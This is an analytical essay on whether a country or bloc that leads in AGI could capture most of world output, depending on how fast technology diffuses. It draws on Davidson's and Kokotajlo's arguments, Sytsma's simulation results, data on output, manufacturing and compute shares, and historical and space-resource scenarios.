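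The American government has also been inconsistent about chip sales to China, its main rival. In January 2026 it loosened the rules on H200 chips after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who argued that giving up the Chinese market would harm the United States. The head of the American export-control agency later pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

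In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume. Reuters noted that the company did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, so the halt is not clear evidence that the government had become stricter. The lobbying before the halt fits Davidson's view that companies would resist an attempt to block diffusion.

### Would allies fear being excluded next?

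If an alliance outgrew everyone else, its members might worry about being excluded next, like the 51 winners in Davidson's example of 100 equal partners.

This fear can prevent an alliance from forming, but it can also hold one together. Suppose three members produce 40%, 35% and 25% of an alliance's output. Any two of them could exclude the third, but the larger of the two would then produce more than half of their combined output and could outgrow its partner. If the smaller one foresees this, it will refuse to exclude the third member, and the alliance will survive.

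The same reasoning applies to larger groups. If the members are almost equal and all think ahead, groups of 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 are stable, because no majority within them would be stable after excluding the rest. A group of 51 is not stable, since 31 of its members could exclude the other 20 and form a stable group. But 63 of Davidson's 100 partners could exclude the other 37 and remain stable. The fear of being excluded next might therefore make the winning alliance larger without protecting the countries left out.

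Real allies are not equal, and by Davidson's figures the United States already produces 49.5% of the output of the alliance described above. If AGI increased the United States' share even slightly, it could try to outgrow its allies. They would therefore have good reason to demand guarantees before helping it exclude anyone else.

Davidson suggests that AI might help countries make binding promises not to split up later. Or they might take the risk, as people do when they join a coup even though this makes later coups more likely. A commenter on his essay questioned whether even a single country would be safe from a breakaway, arguing that its government might lose the power to prevent one if a small elite owned nearly all the wealth and no longer needed the rest of the population.

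### What other countries could do about it

Countries that expected to be left behind could withhold chipmaking machines or raw materials, stop the leader from buying their factories, or pool their money to build their own AI. The leader could retaliate by cutting off their access to its chips and AI services, so they would do best to act before they depended on either. Kokotajlo thinks even a strong embargo might fail, depending on how much industry and raw material the leader needed to start a robot economy.

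Some of these countries also have nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objected that Davidson had overlooked this. He wrote that the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, but the United States cannot dominate either country. Before nuclear weapons, a country needed a large economy to defend itself, but now it needs a second-strike capability, the ability to survive a nuclear attack and respond with a devastating one.

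Winter-Levy said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence still leaves room for coercion and intense competition.

Davidson accepted that he had missed this point, but replied that a country that controlled almost everything in space would dominate the long-run future even if it never controlled Russia or North Korea. He added that it would also gain a huge technological lead, which would probably let it neutralise their nuclear weapons eventually. Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, lists ways AI might do this, such as finding and destroying all of a country's weapons at once, disabling the networks that control them, or improving missile defences.

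*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a similar view to Davidson's. It argues that nuclear weapons would probably only give a country time to protect its ability to strike back, and that a country without comparable AI could not do so fast enough.

Winter-Levy's objection is about what a dominant economy could force other countries to do, not whether one could emerge. Nuclear weapons would not stop the leader's share of output from rising unless other countries used them to demand access to its technology. A threat to start a nuclear war over a refusal to sell robots would be hard to believe, though less so from a government that expected its weapons to become useless within months.

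## What do simulations find when the speed of diffusion is varied?

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulated 4,000 contests between a leader and a follower after AGI. In about half of them, the leader's income per person was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth, the lead faded. But these proportions depend heavily on the range of values allowed for one parameter, which combines how fast the follower copies with how fast the leader's AI improves itself.

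Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. Unlike the decisive strategic advantage that Kokotajlo wrote about, it does not mean that the leader could take over the world. It can also grow out of a modest head start.

### Two blocs and three gaps

The leader and the follower can be countries or alliances. Each produces a single good from capital and labour, and AI can do any work that people can, including physical work. The model tracks the leader's advantage in three areas:

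- technology, meaning how productive each unit of human or AI labour is
- deployment, meaning how much AI labour the bloc actually puts to work
- hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader has twice the follower's level, and 4.6 means it has 100 times. If investment responds quickly, the gap in income per person is the technology gap plus the deployment gap, so a leader with twice the technology and three times the deployment has six times the income per person. If investment responds slowly, the same leader starts with about 3.5 times the follower's income per person and approaches six times as it builds up capital.

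The technology gap, x, changes each year by

dx/dt = b + λx + βz

Here b is a temporary boost that gives the leader its head start, z is the deployment gap, and β measures how much the leader learns from using AI on a larger scale. The most important parameter is λ, the net effect of the technology gap on its own growth. It is negative if copying shrinks the gap faster than the leader's AI can widen it by improving itself, and positive if the opposite is true.

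Suppose the head start leaves the leader's technology 28% better than the follower's, and ignore deployment. The table shows what would happen next.

| λ | What happens to the gap | Leader's technology ÷ follower's after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | Halves every 2.3 years | 1.001 |
| −0.14 | Halves every 5 years | 1.02 |
| 0 | Stays the same | 1.28 |
| 0.10 | Doubles every 7 years | 6.3 |
| 0.20 | Doubles every 3.5 years | About 850,000 |

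The last two rows differ so much because the gap is a logarithm, and doubling it squares the ratio. Sytsma lets λ go as high as 0.5, which would turn the same 28% lead into a ratio with about 2,400 digits. No real economy could grow that much, so the runs with strong feedback are useful only for showing that a gap would become very large.

### How a lead can grow even though technology diffuses

The lead can last even when λ is negative. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use produces data and experience that help improve it. If this loop is strong enough, it can outweigh the effect of copying.

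Let ρ be the strength with which a technology lead increases deployment, and let q be the rate at which a deployment lead fades. If hardware is plentiful and the technology gap stays at x, the deployment gap settles at ρx/q. Learning from deployment then adds βρx/q to the technology gap each year. If p is the rate at which copying shrinks the gap (so p = −λ), copying removes px. The lead therefore grows if

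βρ > pq

For example, take p = 0.14, q = 0.20 and β = 0.1. If ρ is 0.2, learning adds 0.10x a year and copying removes 0.14x, so the lead shrinks. If ρ is 0.4, learning adds 0.20x and the lead grows, but slowly. The gap would take about 21 years to double, so a leader that started 1.5 times ahead would be 2.25 times ahead by then.

A shortage of hardware can stop this loop, because the leader cannot deploy AI that it has no chips to run. But it can also start another one. A richer leader can buy more hardware, which lets it deploy more AI, learn faster and become richer still. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat. With fast investment, it overcomes diffusion if

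βμ > p(r − μ)

where μ is the strength with which extra income increases hardware, and r is the rate at which a hardware lead fades. Sytsma's highest value of μ, 0.1, corresponds roughly to spending an extra 10% of national output on AI infrastructure. With p = 0.14 and r = 0.20, the lead would then grow if β were above 0.14. If μ were 0.01, β would have to be above 2.6, far outside the range of 0 to 1 that he considers. So a hardware moat probably requires an enormous investment programme.

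### What happened in the 4,000 runs

In each run, Sytsma drew each uncertain parameter at random from its range, with every value equally likely. The leader's technology, deployment and hardware got a boost that lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. A 24-month head start therefore refers to how long the boost lasted, not how far behind the follower was. With the largest possible boost, 24 months would make the leader's technology about seven times as good as the follower's.

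The table covers 500 runs for each combination of head start and speed of investment. It shows how many converged, meaning that their feedback was too weak to keep a lead growing, and how many reached a 100-fold income gap by year 20.

| Head start | Converged, fast investment | Converged, slow investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
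| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start made a 100-fold gap more likely but barely changed the share of runs that converged, because the feedback parameters determine whether a lead grows or shrinks, while the head start sets only its initial size. Slow investment delayed the widening of the income gap but could not prevent it when technology and deployment were already diverging.

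In the remaining runs, about 28% of the total, the feedback favoured the leader but the gap did not reach 100-fold. By year 20, the leader's income in these runs averaged about 1.3 times the follower's. If the blocs had equal populations, the leader would produce 57% of their combined output. By Sytsma's classification, a country could therefore have a decisive economic advantage and still be far from dominating world output after 20 years.

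A 100-fold gap in the model's income per person would give the leader 99% of the combined output if the two populations were equal, and 96% if the follower had four times as many people.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had a positive λ. Of the rest, 80 reached it mainly through the hardware moat and two through learning from deployment alone, because a shortage of hardware usually limited the growth of deployment. In a blog post, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

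### How much the range of λ matters

Sytsma drew λ from the range −0.30 to 0.50. Positive values, which mean the feedback favours the leader, make up 62.5% of that range. In this model, a positive λ almost always makes the gap grow, so only about 37.5% of the runs had much chance of converging.

About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should therefore have had a positive λ, and 1,942 of these (roughly 78%) reached a 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5%) did. If the chance of a positive λ were 25% and the rest of the simulation were unchanged, about 23% of runs would reach a 100-fold gap instead of 51%. If the chance were 10%, about 13% would.

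A simple calculation comes close to reproducing the headline result. A six-month head start with an average boost makes the leader's technology about 28% better, as in the example above. Technology alone then produces a 100-fold gap within 20 years if λ is above roughly 0.15, as it is in 44% of Sytsma's range. In his full simulation, 45% to 53% of the runs with a six-month head start reached a 100-fold gap. The result therefore depends heavily on the upper limit of λ, which is based on little evidence.

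He derives it from estimates by Eth and Davidson of how much AI could speed up software research:

upper limit = θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4

AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumes that AI researchers would make this progress four times faster (m = 4) and that half of software progress would carry over to technology in general (s = 0.5). He also assumes that a quarter of the speed-up would remain as an advantage after the follower had copied what it could (θ = 0.25). This gives a lasting advantage of about 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5.

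He bases the value of s on evidence that better algorithms account for about 40% to 60% of progress in frontier AI. But he chose the value of θ, which represents diffusion, for simplicity. The table shows how much the results depend on θ.

| Share of the speed-up that survives diffusion | Upper limit of λ | Draws above 0 | Draws above 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.105 | 26% | 0% |
| 25% (Sytsma's assumption) | 0.5 | 62.5% | 44% |
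| 50% | 1.05 | 78% | 67% |

If only 5% survived, technology alone could turn the 28% lead into at most an eightfold lead in 20 years. Deployment and hardware might still bring some runs to a 100-fold lead, but probably far fewer. If half survived, most runs would probably reach a 100-fold lead.

Using the formula to set λ also causes a problem. The formula gives the amount by which the leader's technology would pull ahead each year, whatever the existing gap, but the equation multiplies λ by that gap. The two agree only when the gap is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. The simulation makes the lead grow more slowly than the formula implies when the gap is smaller than 1, and faster when it is larger. It is hard to say whether this makes 100-fold gaps too common or too rare.

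The lower limit is questionable too. At −0.30, the fastest net diffusion in the simulation, the technology gap takes 2.3 years to halve. Sytsma based this range on studies of how quickly research loses its value, which researchers usually take to be about 15% a year. But research can lose value when someone invents something better as well as when rivals copy it, so these studies do not measure how fast technology spreads between countries.

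Sytsma's range includes the historical rate of about 4% a year at which countries have converged in their use of a typical technology, but nothing as fast as the diffusion in Gan's model of AI capability, where copying alone would halve a gap in about six and a half months. If the range had extended to that speed, only 28% of his draws would have favoured the leader. A whole economy would probably copy more slowly than an AI company, but after AGI it might still halve a gap in less than 2.3 years.

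In robustness checks, Sytsma found that the results barely changed when he used a 50-fold threshold, a lower capital share of income or a wider range of depreciation rates. None of these changes affects the balance between copying and self-improvement, so the checks do not show how much the results depend on it. He presents the simulations as a way to explore what could happen, not as a forecast, so the 39% to 62% of runs that reached the 100-fold threshold should not be read as a probability.

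### If copying gets stronger as the gap grows

In Sytsma's equation, λ stays the same however far behind the follower falls. He acknowledges in a footnote that copying might get stronger as the gap widens, since a follower that is further behind has more to copy. Fewer runs would then diverge, and in those that did, the gap would eventually settle at a "very large, but finite" size instead of growing forever.

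The gap might not be very large, though. If λ starts at 0.25 and falls by 0.05 for each unit of the gap, it reaches zero when the gap is 5, and the leader's technology settles at about 148 times the follower's. If λ falls by 0.2 for each unit instead, the leader's technology settles at only 3.5 times the follower's. If the two economies are otherwise equal, the leader then produces 78% of their combined output.

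Copying also gets stronger in this way in the Nelson–Phelps model. But if a follower fell so far behind that it lacked the absorptive capacity to copy, even assuming a constant λ would overstate its prospects.

### What if the follower tries to stop the leader?

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income reached five times its own. "Full-stack denial" combines restrictions on the leader's access to advanced chips with measures to slow its construction of new hardware. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases. The table shows how often each response prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20 in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

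| Response | Strength | Prevented, positive λ | Prevented, negative λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

When λ was positive and strong denial failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by only 1.3 years on average. Sytsma concludes that followers can do little about self-improving AI once the leader is well ahead. But his strongest package lowers λ by just 0.06, while the average positive value in his range is 0.25. A follower that could cut the leader off from most of its chips might do much more. The success rates for negative λ are also less certain because they come from only about 80 runs.

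Acting earlier helped, especially when λ was positive. In those runs, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if the follower started early, but that share fell quickly with delay. When λ was negative, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, so the follower had more time to decide.

These experiments do not show what would happen if the leader blocked diffusion. Blocking would raise λ, but the effect would depend on how much copying and self-improvement each contribute to λ. If copying removes 14% of the gap each year and AI does not improve itself, λ is −0.14. Stopping all copying would then raise λ only to zero, and the leader's technology lead would stop shrinking. But λ would also be −0.14 if copying removed 34% of the gap each year and self-improvement added 20%. Stopping just half of the copying would then raise λ to 0.03,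 and the lead would start to grow.

Learning from deployment could make blocking more effective. In the earlier example where ρ was 0.2, learning added 0.10x a year to the gap and copying removed 0.14x. If the leader halved the rate of copying, its lead would grow instead of shrinking, though the gap would take more than 30 years to double. A simulation with separate parameters for copying and self-improvement could test how often blocking would turn a shrinking lead into a growing one, but Sytsma's simulation draws only their sum.

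### What other models find

Few other models vary how quickly technology reaches a follower after AGI. The closest is Latham-Proença's, in which developing countries get the leader's boost to growth after a delay that comes mostly from adoption. He tries delays of 5 to 20 years.

In his central case, a 10-year delay makes a country five times poorer than it would have been without one. A five-year delay makes it about 2.2 times poorer, and a 20-year delay about 25 times poorer. A delay of about 29 years would make it 100 times poorer.

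Latham-Proença's gaps are smaller partly because the follower in his model eventually automates as fully as the leader, and partly because he assumes that growth stops accelerating. In Sytsma's runs with a positive λ, the leader's technological advantage keeps reinforcing itself. So the two models differ mostly in their assumptions about growth after AGI, not in their implications for diffusion.

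*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the United States and China and finds better prospects for the follower. The United States keeps a stable lead while AI mainly helps people work. Once AI produces things independently, the number and ability of each country's AI systems matter more, and China could narrow the gap or overtake the United States. These results suggest that a follower could catch up by expanding its own AI workforce, but they do not show how much copying would help.

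Neither Sytsma's model nor Latham-Proença's includes trade, and adding it could change their results. If American AI ran German factories, as Davidson expects, Germany's output could rise rapidly even if no German company copied American technology. The follower in Sytsma's simulation cannot benefit this way. It also has no allies to pool resources with, because the model contains only two blocs.

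## Which country would hold the largest share under each answer?

If technology spread quickly and nobody blocked it, the country with the most industrial capacity would probably produce the most, and China has more than the United States. If technology spread slowly, or the country ahead in AI blocked its spread, that country would probably have the largest share. The size of that share would depend partly on where each country started.

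### Where the countries start

| | Output, market prices | Output, purchasing-power parity | Manufacturing | AI computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.5% | 14.6% | 17% | 75% |
| China | 16.8% | 19.6% | 28% | 15% |
| European Union | about 18% | about 15% | 15% (euro area) | under 5% |
| US-led bloc | 50–54% | about 39% | at least 37% | about 80% |

The market-price shares for the United States and China come from IMF forecasts for 2026 in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). The range for the bloc depends on the EU's share. Davidson put that share at 15%, but it was nearer 18% at 2025 exchange rates.

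Market-rate figures convert each country's output into dollars at the market exchange rate. Purchasing-power parity (PPP) values the same goods and services at the same prices everywhere, so a haircut in Chongqing counts as much as one in Chicago. World output in 2025 was $118 trillion at market rates and $210 trillion at PPP, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). American output is about $31 trillion on both measures, because the US dollar is the reference currency. China's is $19.5 trillion at market rates and about $41 trillion at PPP.

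The choice of measure could decide whether Davidson's argument works, since it requires a country or bloc with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies just about have that at market exchange rates, but not at purchasing power parity (PPP). The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts the PPP share of all 43 advanced economies, including South Korea and Taiwan, at 39.4%. Adding India would raise it to only 47.6%. According to the World Bank's *ICP 2021*, high prices inflate high-income countries' share at market exchange rates by nearly 16 percentage points.

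Neither measure is ideal for forecasting growth after AGI. PPP is better for things a country builds with its own labour and materials, such as power stations, while market prices are better for things it has to import, such as advanced chips. Both include restaurant meals and rents, which would not help build robots. Kokotajlo therefore cares about a country's share of whatever would be useful for further growth.

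Manufacturing and computing power are closer to that, and they favour different countries. Aris (2026), in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing*, reports that China's share of manufacturing has more than tripled since 2004, while America's has fallen from 22% to 17%. ITIF's *New Study Finds US Share of Global Manufacturing Fall to 11 Percent* (2025) cites a United Nations projection that the American share will fall to 11% by 2030. The United States is far ahead in AI computing power, according to the table's figures from MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026).

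The formula from the earlier four-country example shows roughly how these advantages might combine. It treats output as the square root of the product of AI labour and physical capital, and here computing power stands in for AI labour and manufacturing for physical capital. If the United States, China and the rest of the world each used their own AI at home, the United States would produce 45% of the total, China 26% and everyone else 29%. The American share would pass half if American AI did about 1.5 times as much work per chip as AI elsewhere. But the formula gives computing power and manufacturing equal weight, which is arbitrary. If manufacturing had two thirds of the weight, the American share would be 34% and China's 28%.

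Shares of computing power can also change fast. The world's stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. At that pace, today's chips would make up less than 3% of the stock in three years. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the distribution will stay fairly similar anyway, with China at about 15% in 2031, Europe at 5% and the rest of the world outside the United States at 11%. That leaves about 69% for the United States.

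### Britain's rise and the route past one half

No country produces close to half of world output today. Davidson argues in the Forethought essay that a country leading on AI could reach that share, citing Britain, whose share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, a period that includes the Industrial Revolution.

The United States produces about 25% of world output, or about a third as much as the rest of the world combined. Its share cannot grow eightfold, but its output could grow eightfold relative to everyone else's. It would then produce 2.7 times as much as the rest of the world, or about 73% of the total. If China, which now produces about a fifth as much as the rest of the world, made the same relative gain instead, its share would reach about 62%. Measured at purchasing power parity, the same gain would give China a larger share (66%) than it would give the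 United States (58%).

The analogy is weak because Britain's rise took four centuries, and its economy did not grow particularly fast even during the Industrial Revolution. Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development* estimates that output per person rose by 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, only enough to slightly more than double it. Much of the increase in Britain's share therefore came from other things, such as a growing population and slow growth elsewhere.

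Britain also started small. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that its share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to about 9% in 1900. A small country can grow by selling to a much larger world and buying its raw materials, but a country with a quarter of world output would soon run short of foreign customers and suppliers relative to its own size. Britain's empire also gave it markets and materials, partly by force.

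Finally, other countries copied Britain. The United States had overtaken it in income per person by the early twentieth century, though Broadberry attributes this less to copying than to American and German workers leaving agriculture later than British workers did. Britain led the last great acceleration in economic growth, but it never came near producing half of world output, and it later lost its lead.

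However, a country that starts with 25% of world output needs only to triple its output relative to everyone else's to reach half. That would take six years if its relative output grew by 20% a year. China's relative manufacturing output more than tripled in about two decades. This is the best modern example of a rapid rise, but China was a follower that used foreign technology and sold to foreign customers, so it is also evidence of how powerful diffusion can be.

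### Four cases

Nobody knows the copying lag after AGI, so the table uses illustrative values. With strong diffusion, followers are six months behind, like today's best Chinese AI models. With weak diffusion, they are three years behind. A big effort to block diffusion extends the six-month lag to two years, the top of Anthropic's range for a possible American lead in AI, and the three-year lag to five years. The table assumes output doubles every year, as Binder estimates it could in a fully automated economy.

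The ratio of the leader's output to everyone else's starts at its current value and doubles with each doubling of output during the lag. At market prices, the United States starts with 25% of world output, a US-led bloc with 50% and China with 17%.

| Diffusion and blocking | Lag | US leads alone | US-led bloc leads | China leads alone | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, little blocking | 6 months | 32% | 59% | 22% | Much faster growth, or a follower with more industry |
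| Strong, much blocking | 2 years | 57% | 80% | 45% | Theft of the AI, or allies who leave or leak |
| Weak, little blocking | 3 years | 73% | 89% | 62% | The leader's companies building their robots abroad |
| Weak, much blocking | 5 years | 91% | 97% | 87% | War, an embargo, or an early end to growth |

With strong diffusion and little blocking, leading on AI might not give a country the largest share. If China led by six months, it would have 22% of world output and the United States would have 23%. Measured at purchasing power parity, China would be well ahead.

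The result could also reverse if starting shares of manufacturing predicted growth better than shares of output. In that case, an American lead of six months would leave the United States with 22% and China with 26%, and the United States would need a lead of nearly nine months to match China. Most current estimates of its lead in AI models are shorter, and China may already be ahead in robots. China therefore has a good chance of holding the largest share in this case, though neither country would dominate.

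If diffusion is strong and the leader blocks it, the leader's share depends on which countries it shuts out. A US-led bloc could reach 80% of world output, but the United States itself would produce only half of that, or 40% of the world total. Its share would rise to 57% if it also kept its allies two years behind. An American government that cared only about the country's own share would therefore have a reason to exclude its allies. But it would have to give up their factories and ASML's machines, and the allies might join China. The 57% figure leaves out these losses, so it is probably too high.

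If diffusion is weak, the country that leads on AI gets most of world output even without trying. With output doubling every year, a three-year lag amounts to three doublings, the same eightfold gain as in Davidson's British example. The least realistic assumption in this case is that the leader's growth happens at home. If American companies use their AI in foreign factories, as Davidson expects, much of the growth will count as other countries' output.

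If diffusion is weak and the leader also blocks it, one country's share could pass 90%. The main threats to the leader would then be political. Other countries would have the strongest reasons to withhold materials, attack, or demand a share before it was too late.

The speed of growth matters as much as anything in the table. If output doubled every ten years, even a five-year lag would leave the United States with a 32% share. If output doubled every month, a six-month lag would give the United States more than 95%. Faster growth in the leading country could therefore move it from the first case to something like the last, even if others copied it just as quickly.

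### Could a small country outgrow everyone?

Kokotajlo thinks even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a long enough head start in the intelligence explosion. He thinks a few years would definitely be enough and a few months might be. He assumes that nobody attacks the country or imposes a very strong embargo on it.

His example is Israel, which in his scenario has superintelligent AI when the United States is six months away from it. Israel buys the materials it needs with income from exports such as software. By the time American companies are converting their factories to build their first robots, Israel has advanced factories mass-producing much better ones.

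The lead a country would need to pass half of world output depends on its size. The United States would have to be 1.6 doublings ahead of everyone else, China 2.3, and Israel, with about 0.5% of world output, 7.6. If output doubled every year, Israel would need a lead of nearly eight years. With a six-month lead, its economy would have to double about every 24 days. That is far faster than current estimates of how quickly robots and factories could double, but it would be possible if superintelligent AI could invent something like self-copying nanobots.

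Davidson agreed that such fast growth was possible, but questioned why the country, and not just the company, would benefit. An Israeli AI company would find many more factories and customers outside Israel than inside it. He argued that without close cooperation between the company and the government, Israel would outgrow the world only if the company could do so by itself. Kokotajlo had assumed they would cooperate, but he also thought a company might outgrow the world alone.

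He added that Israel would eventually have to use its economic lead to gain territory or expand into space, because otherwise the rest of the world would catch up.

### What happens when growth ends?

Growth cannot accelerate forever. If there is a limit to how good technology can get, the leader will reach it first and slow down while the followers are still improving. In the weak-diffusion case, followers three years behind would reach the limit three years later, and the leader would then lose its technological advantage, even if its share had been 73%.

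Once every country had the same technology, the leader's share might fall below where it started, because output on Earth could depend mostly on land, minerals and sunlight. The United States and China each have only about 6% of the world's land. They could buy resources from other countries, but those countries would have little reason to sell cheaply.

Davidson argues that a leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources that nobody yet controls, such as the high seas and especially space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so using all the energy the Sun emits could raise economic output about a billionfold if raw materials were not a constraint. What happened on Earth would then hardly affect any country's share.

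In the weaker version of the argument, a country with 90% of world output claims 90% of the resources in space, which preserves a lead it would otherwise lose. In the stronger version, a country with 60% of world output claims more than 90% of those resources, because whoever arrives first can take nearly everything. Davidson finds this plausible but does not try to settle it.

Arriving first in space could give a country a much larger share. Suppose two equal countries each double their industry in space every year, and one starts five years earlier. By the time the second starts, the first has 32 times as much industry there. If both keep doubling at the same pace until they have used all the sunlight, the first ends up with 97% of it. On Earth the follower could catch up using its own land and sunlight, but in space the leader would already have taken most of what was available.

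This requires the leader to build self-reproducing industry in space before the followers catch up, and to keep what it has claimed. Growing from using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth to using the Sun's entire output takes about 30 doublings, or 30 years at one doubling a year. The followers would have equally good technology for most of that time, and could try to expand faster or take the leader's equipment by force. Much faster doubling would make the lead easier to defend.

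Other countries would also have to let the leader take control of the solar system. They could foresee that the leader would then be able to dominate them, and they could threaten it while they still had the power. Davidson suggests that the leader might reassure them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but it is unclear whether a leader this far ahead would obey it.

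### What forecasters have published

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of national shares of world output after AGI that specifies how fast technology would spread. Davidson's August 2025 figure of 70% for the United States is the share the country would have if it repeated Britain's relative rise, and he gives no probability of that happening. RAND's simulation has a leader and a follower, but neither is identified as a particular country.

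Forecasts of the American lead in AI are more common. In a 2025 post, the AI Futures Project expected China to stay three to six months behind the United States through 2028, assuming that secrets about algorithms kept leaking and American chip controls remained poorly enforced. It expected China to gather 10% of the world's AI computing power into one national project, while the leading American company had 15–20%. It thought better enforcement could decide whether the American lead shrank to almost nothing by 2030 or remained strong until at least 2035. If the intelligence explosion did not happen until the 2030s, it expected China to be in a strong position because of its energy supply and growing ability to make chips.

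Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028 in May 2026. In one, tighter controls give the United States and its allies a 12- to 24-month lead. In the other, the controls do not tighten, and Chinese companies catch up with American ones or overtake them. The company also says that China could gain an overall advantage with slightly worse AI by deploying it faster at home and abroad. Neither scenario gives countries' shares of output.

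JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (May 2026) judges that the United States has a narrow and fragile overall lead. It describes the United States as betting on having the best AI, and China as betting on using good AI widely, especially in physical industry. The American bet would look better if technology spread slowly between countries after AGI, and the Chinese bet would look better if it spread quickly.

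Conventional economic forecasts give national shares, but they show little sign of AGI. IMF projections in Voronoi's *The $150 Trillion Global Economy in 2030* (2026) put the United States at about 25% of world output in 2030 and China at 17%, almost the same as now. A forecast by the consultancy Cebr gives the United States, China and India a combined 51% in 2040, with China closer to the United States than it is today, according to Voronoi's *The World Economy in 2040, in One Chart* (2026).

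AI is already affecting where growth happens. In October 2026 the IMF said growth was shifting between countries, partly depending on how much each was gaining from demand for AI (Kurtenbach 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). 32 countries accounted for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April. The war in the Middle East had also raised energy prices, so AI explains only part of the shift. The IMF's forecast also assumes that the AI boom will moderate.
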